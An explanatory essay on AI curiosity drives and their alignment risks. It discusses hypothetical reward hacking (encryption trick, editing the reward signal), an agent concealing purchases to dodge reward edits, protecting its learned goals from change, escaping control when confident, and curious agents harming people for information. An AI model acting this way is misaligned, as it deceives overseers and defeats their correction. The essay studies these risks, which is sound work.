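At a conference in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the aim to give an advanced AI, because it would motivate the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that the AI would earn a much higher reward by building a machine that encrypts trivial data and then reveals the key.

Suppose the machine encrypts a million zeros with a secret 128-bit key and shows the robot the result. The result looks random, so the robot needs about a million bits to store it. Then the machine reveals the key. The robot can now replace the whole stream with the key and a short decryption program, perhaps 10,000 bits in all, and it earns a reward of about 990,000 bits. The machine then repeats the process with a new key, which gives the robot rewards more reliably than real scientific discoveries would.

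Schmidhuber describes curiosity as a desire for data that is "non-random" and "non-arbitrary", with a regularity the learner did not already know. The encrypted stream seems not to fit this description, since the robot knew all along that the message was zeros. But his formula counts only the bits saved, not whether the data is arbitrary.

Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked, from the delusion box argument, and Yudkowsky's claim seem to conflict but are compatible, because they concern different learners. An ideal agent that knew how the encryption machine worked could try every key at once, so it would recover the zeros before the machine revealed anything. Even if the key counted as a real fact about the world, learning it would be worth at most 128 bits, the same as 128 boxes with bent coins inside.

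A brain-like learner cannot search through 2¹²⁸ keys, so the robot's compressor needs a million bits until the machine reveals the right key. Compression progress then rewards the robot for the bits saved. The machine has to choose the key, because the trick stops working if the robot chooses it and the compressor uses what the robot remembers. Rewarding information gain instead would also greatly weaken the trick, although the machine could still supply 128 bits at a time for as long as it ran.

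The robot could also create things to discover by forgetting what it knows. If it erases something that earned it 50 bits and then learns it again, Schmidhuber's formula gives rewards of −50 and then +50, which cancel out. If a designer set negative rewards to zero, the robot would gain 50 bits each time it forgot and relearned the same thing.

The robot might also skip learning altogether. If it could edit its steering subsystem, it could fix the reward signal at its maximum. Byrnes describes this as a dilemma, because a value function that predicted rewards perfectly would rate the plan very highly, and one that predicted them imperfectly would already be misaligned with the reward function. Orseau's claim covers agents that want knowledge itself, but a learner trained on curiosity rewards might come to want either knowledge or the reward signal, and its history of rewards would fit both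 equally well.

### Replacing the drive

On *If Anyone Builds It*, the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation of the value of information, meaning how useful it would be to find something out. The calculation can allow for surprises, since an AI can learn from experience which oddities tend to matter. Such an AI might always investigate a strange squawking noise, but look into a discoloured patch of ground only when that took little time or effort.

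Yudkowsky and Soares think human curiosity is an inefficient way to gain useful knowledge. People get absorbed in useless puzzle games, and the mathematics of lightning often bores students, although it has far more practical value than stories about Thor. An AI with limited resources would have a reason to cut out this waste.

Whether curiosity wastes time depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a baking robot spends three hours a day studying the speckles on the worktop. If it mainly wanted to make good bread, it could drop its curiosity and gain three hours. But those hours might be well spent if it mainly wanted to discover things, and it would then have no further goal to use in calculating the value of information.

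Another argument on the same website supports the opposite conclusion. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible considers changing itself into one that wants happiness. It correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but also that there would be fewer cubes. It refuses because it judges the plan by what it wants now. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted discoveries would refuse to become one that didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect pressure towards efficiency only if the AI doesn't prefer to pursue information in an emotional way.

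So the outcome depends on what the value function has come to favour by the time the agent can change itself. A robot that wanted discoveries might keep that aim but replace the crude signal behind it. For instance, it might replace a visit count that sends it back to the speckles with a better estimate of what it could learn. A robot that had come to value sensors and computers might treat curiosity as a distraction and remove it. In both cases the robot would be protecting the goals it has learned, because the reward function that produced them may interfere with them. *Reward Function Design* gives the human example of alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function to agree with their value function.

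Byrnes expects that an agent that wants something will usually want to keep wanting it, because the obvious result of wanting it is getting it. People often wish they wanted different things, but he thinks this almost always involves pride or shame about how others see them. A learner without social drives would be less likely to want to lose its curiosity for those reasons. He also thinks an agent could change its motivations without changing its code, because what it is thinking about when a reward arrives affects what gets credit for the reward.

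### A short planning horizon

One proposed safeguard is to make the agent short-sighted. The robot's upgrade takes five days and pays off only if the robot looks more than ten days ahead, so a designer could prevent it by having the robot count only the next week's rewards. However, an upgrade that doubles the rate of discovery pays off for any agent that looks more than twice as far ahead as the upgrade takes. Renting computing power online might take five minutes, which would be worthwhile for any agent that looked more than ten minutes ahead.

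A learned value function can also reflect rewards beyond the planner's horizon. If the robot plans only one day at a time but has learned to rate a well-equipped kitchen highly, it will still work towards one, because the rating includes the value of later discoveries. To limit this effect, designers discount future rewards, so that each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by a fixed fraction γ. If the robot will run indefinitely, the five-day upgrade is worthwhile when γ⁵ is more than one half, which requires γ to be above about 0.87.

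Discounting future rewards heavily enough would remove most of the motive, but it would also make the agent less capable. Burda and colleagues' agents rarely learned to save keys in *Montezuma's Revenge* because the benefit came so much later, and a scientist who couldn't wait a month for a result would accomplish little. Byrnes expects a developer that built only short-sighted agents to lose out to a less careful competitor. He still leaves room for a capable agent that cares about more than the distant future, since people have a mixture of preferences, including some about how they act in the present, and human societies still developed science and a global economy. Nobody yet knows how to build that mixture into a machine.

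### Rule 110 and the passive learner

If a curious agent can easily generate novelty itself, it might ignore the outside world forever, like the learner in *Two subsystems* that runs Rule 110 in its head. The rule works out each row of black and white cells from the row before. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Repeating this produces patterns that drift, collide and create other patterns, and with a suitable starting row it can carry out any calculation that a computer can. A learner with a good memory could watch these patterns with its camera switched off, and would appear useless but harmless.

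A learner absorbed in imagining a cellular automaton would have much the same motive as the agent that covers the Earth with computers to calculate π. Both have found an endless supply of patterns, and the main difference is how much hardware they use. A person might update a few cells a second in their head, while a computer chip can update billions. If faster updating brought faster discoveries, the learner would have a reason to get a chip, and then more chips. If its own thinking limited how fast it made discoveries, it would have a reason to enlarge its mind. It would stay passive only if it failed to realise this, had no means of acting on it, or was too short-sighted to care. It would also lose its supply of patterns if its disappointed developers switched it off.

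The learner might not stay with Rule 110 anyway. Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested their theory on it and two other systems, and report that the experiments confirmed the predicted trends. Under the assumptions that allow for further progress, the chance of another breakthrough is roughly 2⁻ᵍ, where g is the number of bits of complexity the learner's explanations have gained since the last one that helped. If g is 10, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. A learner that judged its prospects this way would abandon a pattern that had stopped yielding progress. It might then try another starting row or turn its attention to the kitchen.

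Developers would also have little use for a learner that ignored them, so they would probably add a drive to attend to people and technology, and try again. The learners they deployed would therefore mostly be ones that found the outside world interesting.

### Repair by the developers

Developers can correct odd behaviour through what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train the agent, watch what it does, and if that is wrong, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and start again. When the boat in *Coast Runners* goes round in circles, the designer can add rewards for passing points along the course. Researchers have made progress on noisy televisions in the same way, by designing new rewards that avoid traps that caught agents using older ones. In the bread company, somebody would notice the invoices for extra sensors and add a penalty for unauthorised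 spending.

A penalty rules out one plan without changing the motive behind it. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary AI that is rewarded for making people smile and considers injecting them with heroin. After the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs, the AI becomes more capable and looks for a way to make people's brains produce their own opiates. Similarly, the bread company's robot might respond to the spending penalty by borrowing sensors or persuading a colleague to order them.

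The loop stops working when the agent understands it. If the robot knows that its developers edit its reward whenever they dislike what it does, it can plan to avoid the edits. Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. The robot considers ordering sensors openly, predicts that the developers would edit its reward and that it would make fewer discoveries, and rates the plan poorly. It then considers listing the sensors under oven maintenance, predicts no edit, and rates that plan highly. The robot can do this without any hostility, as long as it can predict what its developers will do. From then on, an auditor might be unable to tell whether a robot is content with its equipment or concealing its plans.

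More testing would not necessarily reveal the difference. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the most fundamental problem is that developers need an AI to reject catastrophic options but cannot safely offer it a real one to see whether it will. They have to judge from milder tests, which Yudkowsky compares to drawing balls from one barrel to learn what is in another.

Developers could still repair the agent if it revealed its motives before it became good at hiding them. Curiosity might make this more likely, because the agent might break rules while it was still clumsy, to learn how developers react. Byrnes fears instead that the agent would make a serious attempt to escape control only when it expected to succeed, just as people tend not to launch coups until they are reasonably confident. If developers could read the agent's plans from its internal activity, they would not have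 to depend on its behaviour alone, which is one reason Byrnes wants more work on interpretability.

The difficulty, as he describes it, is that the learner's safety has to come from a different source later in training. At first, the learner is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its values. By the time it is competent enough to interfere, it has to be willing to accept them. If curiosity supplied nearly all the reward in between, little in its training would have taught it to accept them.

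## Arguments over whether a curious agent would care about people

A robot that hides its sensor orders from its developers might still find the developers interesting. People talk, quarrel, invent recipes and change their minds, so a curious learner has much more to find out about them than about an oven. Some people in AI have concluded that a curious superintelligence would want to keep humanity around.

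### Why people might be worth keeping

Elon Musk made this idea the safety plan of xAI, the AI company he launched in July 2023. He said that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. According to an earlier Fortune (2023) article, he also said that humanity is probably more interesting than all the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined.

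Musk also preferred curiosity to explicit moral rules. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes two of his reasons: somebody would have to choose whose morality to program, and an AI with a precise idea of good might flip to the exact opposite. Alexander sees little evidence of such flips. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and he found that it still refused to praise Hitler after praising a series of other historical figures at his prompting. He adds that if flips did happen, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

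Musk has kept to the plan. When xAI launched its Grok 4 chatbot in July 2025, he compared AI to an immensely clever child whose parents could still teach it to be truthful. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a mind trying to understand the universe would want to know "where will humanity go?" In a filing for its stock market listing that May, SpaceX described Grok as "truth-seeking", which it defined as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". This differs somewhat from curiosity, because an agent could hold accurate beliefs about everything it looked at and still have no wish to look at people.

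Schmidhuber has made a similar prediction for years. He expects curious AIs to be fascinated by life and by the civilization that made them, at least until they fully understand both. He thinks they will then be interested mostly in one another, and that their lack of interest in people may give people some protection.

The hopeful argument is strongest as a comparison of what an AI would gain and lose by eliminating humanity. When Musk said that most of what colonizes the galaxy will be robots, Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find those more interesting than humans. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would allow only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all identical, and that the AI would lose everything it could have learned by watching humanity develop. Patel granted that an AI might then keep people on Earth and also build a million varieties of robot. Earth catches less than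 a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent able to use the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. Extinction is also irreversible, so an agent unsure how much it had left to learn from people would have a reason to wait, just as the ideal knowledge seeker would save for last a door that might lock behind it.

This argument doesn't require the agent to be kind, so it is better than the slogan about interesting humans suggests. But it works best for an agent that has already spread through the solar system. While the agent is still on Earth, people use land and electricity that it could use, and they can switch it off.

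Musk doesn't claim to be certain. "These things are only probabilities", he told Patel, and he doesn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He repeated in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would want to foster humanity and see what it became. The interview was recorded in August 2026 and broadcast in October, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In the same interview, which appeared in Chinese translation as 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he said that a superintelligence probably wouldn't care about us, and might leave us alone much as people leave chimpanzees alone in the jungle. Patel had already objected that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees, which are still an endangered species.

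### Interest without concern

Being interested in someone is different from wanting things to go well for them. Byrnes has imagined being in a burning house with an AI that cares about his welfare but is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire. The AI is torn over whether to rescue him. An AI driven only by curiosity would not have this conflict, because it would not care about his welfare.

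Suppose a colleague in the test kitchen reaches for a tray that the robot knows is hot. The robot has warned people many times, and they always step back, so it expects to gain only 0.1 bits from another warning. It has never seen anyone burn a hand, so it expects to gain 1 bit by keeping quiet. A reward for information gain therefore favours silence, because the formula has no term for the injury. This doesn't require any malice, and the same reward would favour a warning if the robot had seen a hundred burns but never tried warning anyone.

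Alexander makes the point with fruit flies, which many scientists study out of curiosity but which seldom benefit from being studied. He suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists compare groups to find out what causes what, and an agent rewarded for information gain would have the same reason to do so.

Patel made a related objection with human examples. Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered new science, so they must have been rigorous about the truth in their field, yet nobody would want them to become ever more powerful. Musk replied that scientists who can't escape a system will do physics within it. That may excuse some of them, but it gives no reason to think being good at physics makes anyone care about people.

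### Capable people with little concern for others

If intelligence required ordinary social drives, any capable curious agent would have them, and the worry about burning houses would mostly disappear. Byrnes's main evidence that it doesn't is the "high-functioning sociopaths" he has known. In *Two subsystems* he observes that they can correctly say what honour or justice requires but aren't motivated by it. He compares a moral appeal to telling somebody that they ought to put pebbles in their ears. They will ask why, and no answer will motivate them unless it eventually appeals to something they already want.

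Research on psychopathy supports much of this. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima and colleagues, reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test whether the offenders cared.

Other studies suggest that people with psychopathy can understand others when they try, but do it less automatically. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands touching each other in loving, painful or rejecting ways. Their brains responded less than other men's, but most of the difference went away when the researchers asked them to empathise. In 2018, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found something similar with a simpler task, in which male prisoners had to take account of what another person could see.

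Psychopaths aren't unusually intelligent. Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined many studies in 2019 and found that people with more psychopathic traits scored slightly lower on intelligence tests, with a correlation weaker than −0.1. That difference is far too small to suggest that intelligence depends on sympathy.

The standard checklist for psychopathy, by the psychologist Robert Hare, lists a need for stimulation and a tendency to get bored alongside callousness and lack of remorse. People with high scores often seek new experiences while caring little about anyone around them. A strong taste for novelty evidently doesn't have to lead to concern for others, though the comparison is rough because thrill-seeking differs from wanting to understand the world.

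These people are a poor guide to what a curious machine would do. They differ from ordinary people in more than their lack of sympathy, since in some experiments they are also slow to learn which actions bring punishment. They also want money, sex and power over others, while a learner driven only by curiosity would start with none of those desires. Most of the research took place in prisons, so it covers few of the successful people Byrnes has in mind. The research supports fairly well the claim that intelligence doesn't need typical social drives, but it isn't enough to predict how an agent with no social drives at all would treat people.

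### Cannell's three motives

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, disagrees with Byrnes about what motivates people. He thinks most human behaviour comes from a general learning system that pursues a mixture of empowerment, curiosity and altruism. He considers hunger, thirst and pain secondary, because a drive like hunger, which a meal soon satisfies, can't train a whole brain.

By empowerment Cannell means how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens next. The usual measure is

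uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

Suppose the robot can ask its colleague for four things, and asks for each equally often. If she always does as it asks, there are four equally likely outcomes and the request determines which one occurs, so the robot's empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If she ignores the request and does one of the four at random, its empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore favour an obedient colleague, while one rewarded for prediction error would favour a colleague who acts at random, but neither reward depends on how the colleague feels.

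Cannell thinks that much of human social life follows from empowerment. Other people are hard to influence, so children put enormous effort into learning how. Social status is a rough measure of their success, so he sees no need for a separate innate drive for it. He also doubts that babies need an innate bias towards speech, because they hear so much of it that any good learner would pick it up. On this view, a brain-like AI raised on human experience would absorb values within the human range, much as a child does.

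Cannell treats altruism as separate from the other two motives. In his account, the brain works out what other people want and adds some of those wants to its own. He thinks designers will want something similar in an AI, and he and Byrnes mostly agree that designers would have to build it in. A learner with only the other two motives would try to understand people and influence them.

Cannell's list is also less well tested than it may seem. Agents that Gruaz and colleagues rewarded only for empowerment barely explored their maps, though Cannell proposes combining empowerment with curiosity. People with very little altruism learn nearly as well as everyone else, which is surprising if altruism is a core part of how people learn.

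### Cheaper ways to study people

Even an agent that found people fascinating might not need to keep eight billion of them. Soares writes in a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive, though he doesn't argue the point there. Alexander argues that a curious AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles, and then run simulations. The simulated people might be as crude as the residents of the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

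How well this would work depends on what the agent can learn from a simulation. An ideal knowledge seeker could learn nothing from a program it had written, so it would have to keep observing real people. A brain-like learner could make discoveries in its simulation, as it could with Rule 110. It would still need real people to find out where the simulation was wrong, but a few hundred might be enough.

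A curious agent could also lose interest in people. Suppose studying people earns it 1,000 points in the first year and half as much each year after that, while a laboratory on the same land would earn 10 every year. In the seventh year, studying people still earns about 16 points, but in the eighth it earns about 8, and the agent would do better with the laboratory. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, the scientists went back to other experiments.

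People, unlike rats, keep inventing things. If new music, jokes and sciences kept the yearly figure above 10, the agent in this example would never switch, which is roughly what Musk means when he talks about watching humanity develop. But a more capable learner would need fewer examples to see where a culture was heading. It might also need to study people only once. A commenter on Soares's post notes that every kitten has to learn to hunt through play, whereas engineers could copy a trained network into any number of robot cats. They could also copy a network that had finished studying people.

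The agent might also prefer something more interesting than people. Patel suggested that humans are less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into, and Alexander wondered whether, after a thousand years of studying people, an AI would rather have intelligent lizards. Musk's reply about resources partly answers this, since an agent with plenty of room could keep people as well as whatever it found more interesting.

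### Which kind of curiosity the agent would learn

All these arguments depend on developers knowing what their agent is curious about, and Alexander doubts that they would. He imagines developers who reward an AI whenever it seems curious, until it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. Many different aims could produce this behaviour. The AI might want to know where every atom in the solar system is, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate matters. Or it might value complexity by a mathematical measure on which random noise scores higher than people. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, since its owner could order it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

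A brain-like learner would avoid part of this problem. A formula would calculate its curiosity reward from its own predictions, so no judge would have to decide what looked curious. But its value function would still have to generalise from experience, which could lead the learner to value the people who helped it make discoveries, just as it might come to value sensors.

That would still not amount to caring about people. A robot that valued the technician who fits its sensors would want her at work, but would have no reason to be pleased when she went on holiday.

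The choice of formula affects the other objections as well.

| Objection | Prediction error | Visit counts and random network distillation | Information gain and learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise would be more rewarding than people | Yes, because static is harder to predict than any person | Often, because every frame of static is new | No, because the agent learns nothing from noise |
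| People would become boring | Only partly, because nobody is fully predictable | Familiar people would, but strangers and odd situations would not | Yes, once the agent stopped learning from them |
| Harming people could be rewarding | If their reactions were hard to predict | If the agent had rarely seen such a thing | If the result taught the agent something |
| Simulated people could replace real ones | If the agent couldn't predict them | If they produced unfamiliar scenes | Learning progress could reward discoveries in a simulation, but ideal information gain would not |

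Fixing one problem with the hopeful case therefore creates another. An agent rewarded for prediction error would find people interesting for as long as they stayed unpredictable, but it would find a television showing static more interesting. Researchers solved the static problem by rewarding agents only for what they can learn, but that reward gives an agent no reason to stay interested in people once it has learned what it can from them.

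### Whether a future of discoveries would be worth anything

If the agent replaced people with laboratories, it would go on making discoveries, and these might have some value even with no humans left. But Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future without a detailed inheritance from human values would contain "almost nothing of worth", because leaving out even one value can ruin the rest. In his best-known example, a mind with every human value except boredom finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.

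A curious agent has something like boredom built in, so it might escape that fate. Two of Yudkowsky's other examples fit a curious agent better. One is a mind that has the feeling of making important discoveries but never makes any. The robot with the encryption machine comes close to this, since it earns huge rewards for learning again and again that a message consists of zeros. The other is an agent that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible.

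He also warns against assuming that every mind would love novelty. In his view, most possible agents would explore just enough to find a good option and then repeat it, and the human dislike of repetition is a quirk of evolution. A learner with a curiosity reward would be an exception because its designers gave it that drive, and only for as long as it kept it.

Critics have questioned how fragile value is. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), points out that programs trained on photographs can generate convincing faces without leaving out the nose, so an AI that learned human values from examples might not leave out anything vital either. This is a fair reply when developers are trying to copy human values, but it helps much less with a curiosity-driven learner, whose developers have copied only one of them.

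In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano says he thinks that some AIs with aims unlike ours could still be good successors to humanity, and that working out which ones is a hard and neglected moral question. A conscious agent that kept finding and enjoying difficult truths would have a better claim to being a good successor than Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the agent weren't conscious, its future would have value only if knowledge is worth having when nobody enjoys it. Even if it is, that future would have little value if the agent were rewarded for prediction error, because the agent might spend all of it watching static.

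## Whether curiosity can be mixed with other rewards or switched off

A bread company's developers would probably combine curiosity with other rewards while it helped a robot learn to bake, then reduce or remove the curiosity reward, because the company would not want a robot driven only by discoveries.

### Curiosity as a way to get started

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that developers could probably switch off a learner's innate curiosity drive once it has learned from experience that looking into surprises tends to be useful. He thinks it needs the drive early in training, when it knows nothing about the world or itself and cannot tell what would be useful to find out. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, might later seek out new information much as a curious person would, but only because doing so had helped it before. *The technical alignment problem* adds that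 switching the drive off should eventually make the AI more capable, presumably because it would stop pursuing discoveries that don't help with its work.

An agent can decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it can expect to do if it finds something out before it acts:

value of information = expected result with the answer − expected result without it

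Suppose the robot is baking a batch of bread, and there is a 20% chance that the oven runs too hot. At the normal setting, the batch earns 100 points if the oven is accurate and nothing if it runs hot. At a low setting, it earns 70 either way. If the robot doesn't check the oven, its best choice is the normal setting, which averages 80. If it checks with a thermometer, it can use the normal setting when the oven is accurate and the low one when it isn't, for an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. The value of information is therefore 14 points. If the time spent checking reduces the score by 5 points, the robot still checks, for an expected net gain of 9 points, although it gets no reward for reading the thermometer. If the chance of a hot oven were only 1%, the information would be worth 0.7 points and the robot would skip the check.

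If the robot were rewarded only for information gain, it would count the speckles on the worktop before checking the oven. Finding out whether the number of speckles is odd or even settles 1 bit of uncertainty, while checking the oven settles 0.72 bits. But counting the speckles has zero value of information, because the answer would not change how the robot bakes.

An agent that already makes this calculation well has little reason to want to enjoy finding things out too. *If Anyone Builds It* compares adding that enjoyment to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors. The drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries, and you might keep opening and closing the door without ever getting in.

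But the calculation requires the robot to know that ovens can run hot, that heat burns bread, and roughly how likely each outcome is. On its first day it knows none of this, so its estimate of the value of opening a drawer would be meaningless.

### Learning to explore from ordinary rewards

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that an AI needs an innate curiosity drive even at the start. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern argues that training with an ordinary reward will produce curiosity wherever curiosity helps the agent get more of that reward. This requires surroundings with surprises that the agent can learn to exploit, and an agent that remembers what it finds and lives long enough to benefit. Gwern points out that plants are never curious and that herbivores are not very curious.

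Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested a similar idea with two tasks. In one, the agent chose among three slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. In the other, it crossed a small grid with holes in it to reach a goal. The machines or the grid stayed the same for a number of rounds and then changed. The agent earned reward only for payouts or for reaching the goal quickly. The table shows its score for different average numbers of rounds between changes, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

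| Rounds between changes | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

When the machines rarely changed, the agent explored first and then settled on a good one. It scored higher than Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which reached 0.614. When the machines changed after every round, what the agent learned was no use later, and it did about as well as random play. On the grid, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.120 when it could look back over only a quarter as much of its experience.

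However, Rentschler and Roberts built these agents on Llama 3.2, a language model already trained on a great deal of text, and then trained them on records of random moves. Random moves will sometimes reach the goal on a small grid, but they would rarely get a player to a key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *MetaCURE* (2020) describes another system that learns how to explore new tasks, and that system performed far worse when the researchers removed its curiosity reward.

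Gwern also suggests ways to explore without making any individual agent curious. Developers could train an agent in simulations that vary at random, or pool the experience of many agents. For example, each of 100 robots could pick one theory of how the oven works, at random but weighted by how probable the theory is, and act on it until it succeeded or failed. The fleet would explore well even though each robot kept to a single theory.

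Developers can also let an agent learn from people's exploration. Language models, such as Gwern's example of GPT-4, became highly capable without an innate curiosity drive, mainly by learning to predict text that people had written. A capable AI therefore doesn't need a curiosity reward if people have already done the exploring, but a learner starting from nothing might still need one, because it would lack that text, much of which records what curious people found out over centuries. Byrnes attributes the abilities of language models overwhelmingly to imitation and expects a brain-like learner to work differently.

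A brain-like learner that watched videos before it first moved might need curiosity only briefly, or not at all. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* entirely from recorded experience, by practising inside its own world model. An earlier Dreamer had already collected diamonds from scratch, without human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy found them within 100 million steps, and that the agent learned mainly from predicting its surroundings, with less help from task rewards. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for a learner that has no recordings and is unlikely to find rewards by moving at random.

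### Experiments with weaker and fading curiosity

Researchers who weaken or fade a curiosity reward usually want to know how much of it gives the best score on a task. Chen, Hong and colleagues compared methods on 61 Atari games in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). An agent rewarded for both the score and novelty, measured by random network distillation, had a 49% chance of beating an agent rewarded only for the score. Curiosity improved performance in *Montezuma's Revenge* but worsened it in *James Bond*.

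An experiment on a small map illustrated the problem. The map had a goal at the top and a corridor along the bottom, where dots appeared in new places each time. An agent rewarded for both novelty and reaching the goal spent its time with the dots and did worse than an agent with no curiosity.

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the agent together, one on the score alone and one on the score plus curiosity. The program gave the score more weight when the curious version scored lower than the other, and gave curiosity more weight when the curious version scored higher. This method had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained only on the score, and a 59% chance of beating one whose curiosity faded on a fixed schedule. In most games the program turned curiosity down as training went on, but in a few, including *Carnival*, it turned curiosity up near the end.

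*CDE* trained a small language model on mathematics with a bonus for improbable answers, and compared schedules for fading out the bonus. The table gives the average score on four sets of problems.

| Curiosity bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Never faded | 48.2% |
| Faded in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Faded along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| Kept strong, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

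The bonus didn't help on average if it stayed, and helped most if it was strong early and then disappeared, as Byrnes would predict. The differences are small, though, and the model had learned from a lot of text before the experiment began.

The program also limited the bonus to a fixed fraction of the task reward. If the limit were one third, an answer that scored −1 for being wrong could never total more than −0.67, however unusual it was. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty that prevents a few very improbable words from dominating the curiosity reward.

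Some newer methods keep a small curiosity reward until the end of training. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on open mathematical problems while the models tried to solve them. A second network predicted how the model's internal state would change with each word, and the model earned a bonus for some of the prediction errors. The bonus shrank during training to a set minimum. With the largest model, the bonus raised the average score on a problem about Hadamard matrices from 0.7846 to 0.9284, but it made little or no difference on the other mathematical problems. In tests on a smaller model, the best starting weight for the bonus was 0.3 on some tasks and 0.5 on others, while a weight of 0.8 did worse on some tasks than no bonus.

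*What You Think is What You See* (2026) found that curiosity reward weights between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best for agents that use both pictures and language. Resetting the curiosity reward to stop it from fading too early also helped the agents do better later in training. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fading bonus to get a model to consult textbooks. Without the bonus, the model might avoid textbooks at first because it hasn't learned to use them, and later because it can solve more problems without them.

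In all these experiments the agents had some other reward from the start, so curiosity was never their primary drive. The researchers measured how well the agents performed, but not what they had come to want. The results support Byrnes's claim that curiosity can help early and get in the way later, but they don't show what would happen to a learner whose values had formed almost entirely under curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues list balancing curiosity and task rewards as an open problem even for today's language-model agents, partly because these agents can do almost anything they can put into words.

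### Curiosity plus money, or plus people

Byrnes asked Cannell to imagine a developer, Alice, who wants an AI to make her as much money as possible, so she rewards it for curiosity and for every increase in her bank balance. Cannell thought this would obviously be disastrous. Once the AI was more capable than people, its best plan would probably be to take control of the account, and Alice would no longer matter to it. Byrnes agreed, but thought there was a good chance somebody would try it anyway.

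The balance of such a mixture can change even if the formula stays the same. Suppose Alice's agent earns 10 points a day from discoveries and 2 from money in its first year. If discoveries become half as frequent each year while its income doubles, it will earn 2.5 points a day from discoveries and 8 from money in its third year. Its values would have formed mostly under curiosity, but most of its reward would now come from money. The two rewards also wouldn't restrain each other, since money buys sensors and discoveries can help an agent make money.

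Cannell doubts that combining curiosity with a different second reward would be much easier, because he thinks getting a powerful agent to pursue any particular goal is about as hard as getting it to care about people. He thinks most attempts would produce either a weak agent or one that just sought power.

Byrnes would combine curiosity with a drive to attend to people and language. He thinks the learner might also need this second drive only early in training. Cannell thinks a well-designed general drive would lead the learner to people without a separate drive for that.

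A robot could also easily game a simple attention drive. If it earned a point for every minute of speech it heard, it could leave a radio on all day. Curiosity might partly correct this by making people who answer questions more rewarding than a familiar broadcast. But the two drives together would still only affect what the robot learned about, and would not make it want people to be well. Byrnes also lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but says nobody knows how to build one.

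Developers could instead give the two rewards to different parts of the agent. *MetaCURE* trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. Developers could later discard the exploration policy from such a system and keep the task policy. This would be harder with a brain-like learner that used a single value function to judge all its plans, because curiosity would have influenced how it valued every plan.

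### What could go wrong with removal

Byrnes considers the curiosity drive less worrying than some other parts of the alignment problem, because removing it should eventually improve performance. Developers would then have a commercial reason to remove it. But the drive might become dangerous before it stops being useful.

Switching off a reward also leaves the learned values in place. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop lasting instincts and desires about information. If the robot received no reward at all after its curiosity reward was switched off, its interest in discoveries would fade as they went unrewarded, and it would have nothing else to pursue, so its developers would need another reward ready. Suppose they rewarded it for baking bread. Investigating things would often help it bake, so its value function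 would keep assigning some value to discoveries, and its interest in them might never fade.

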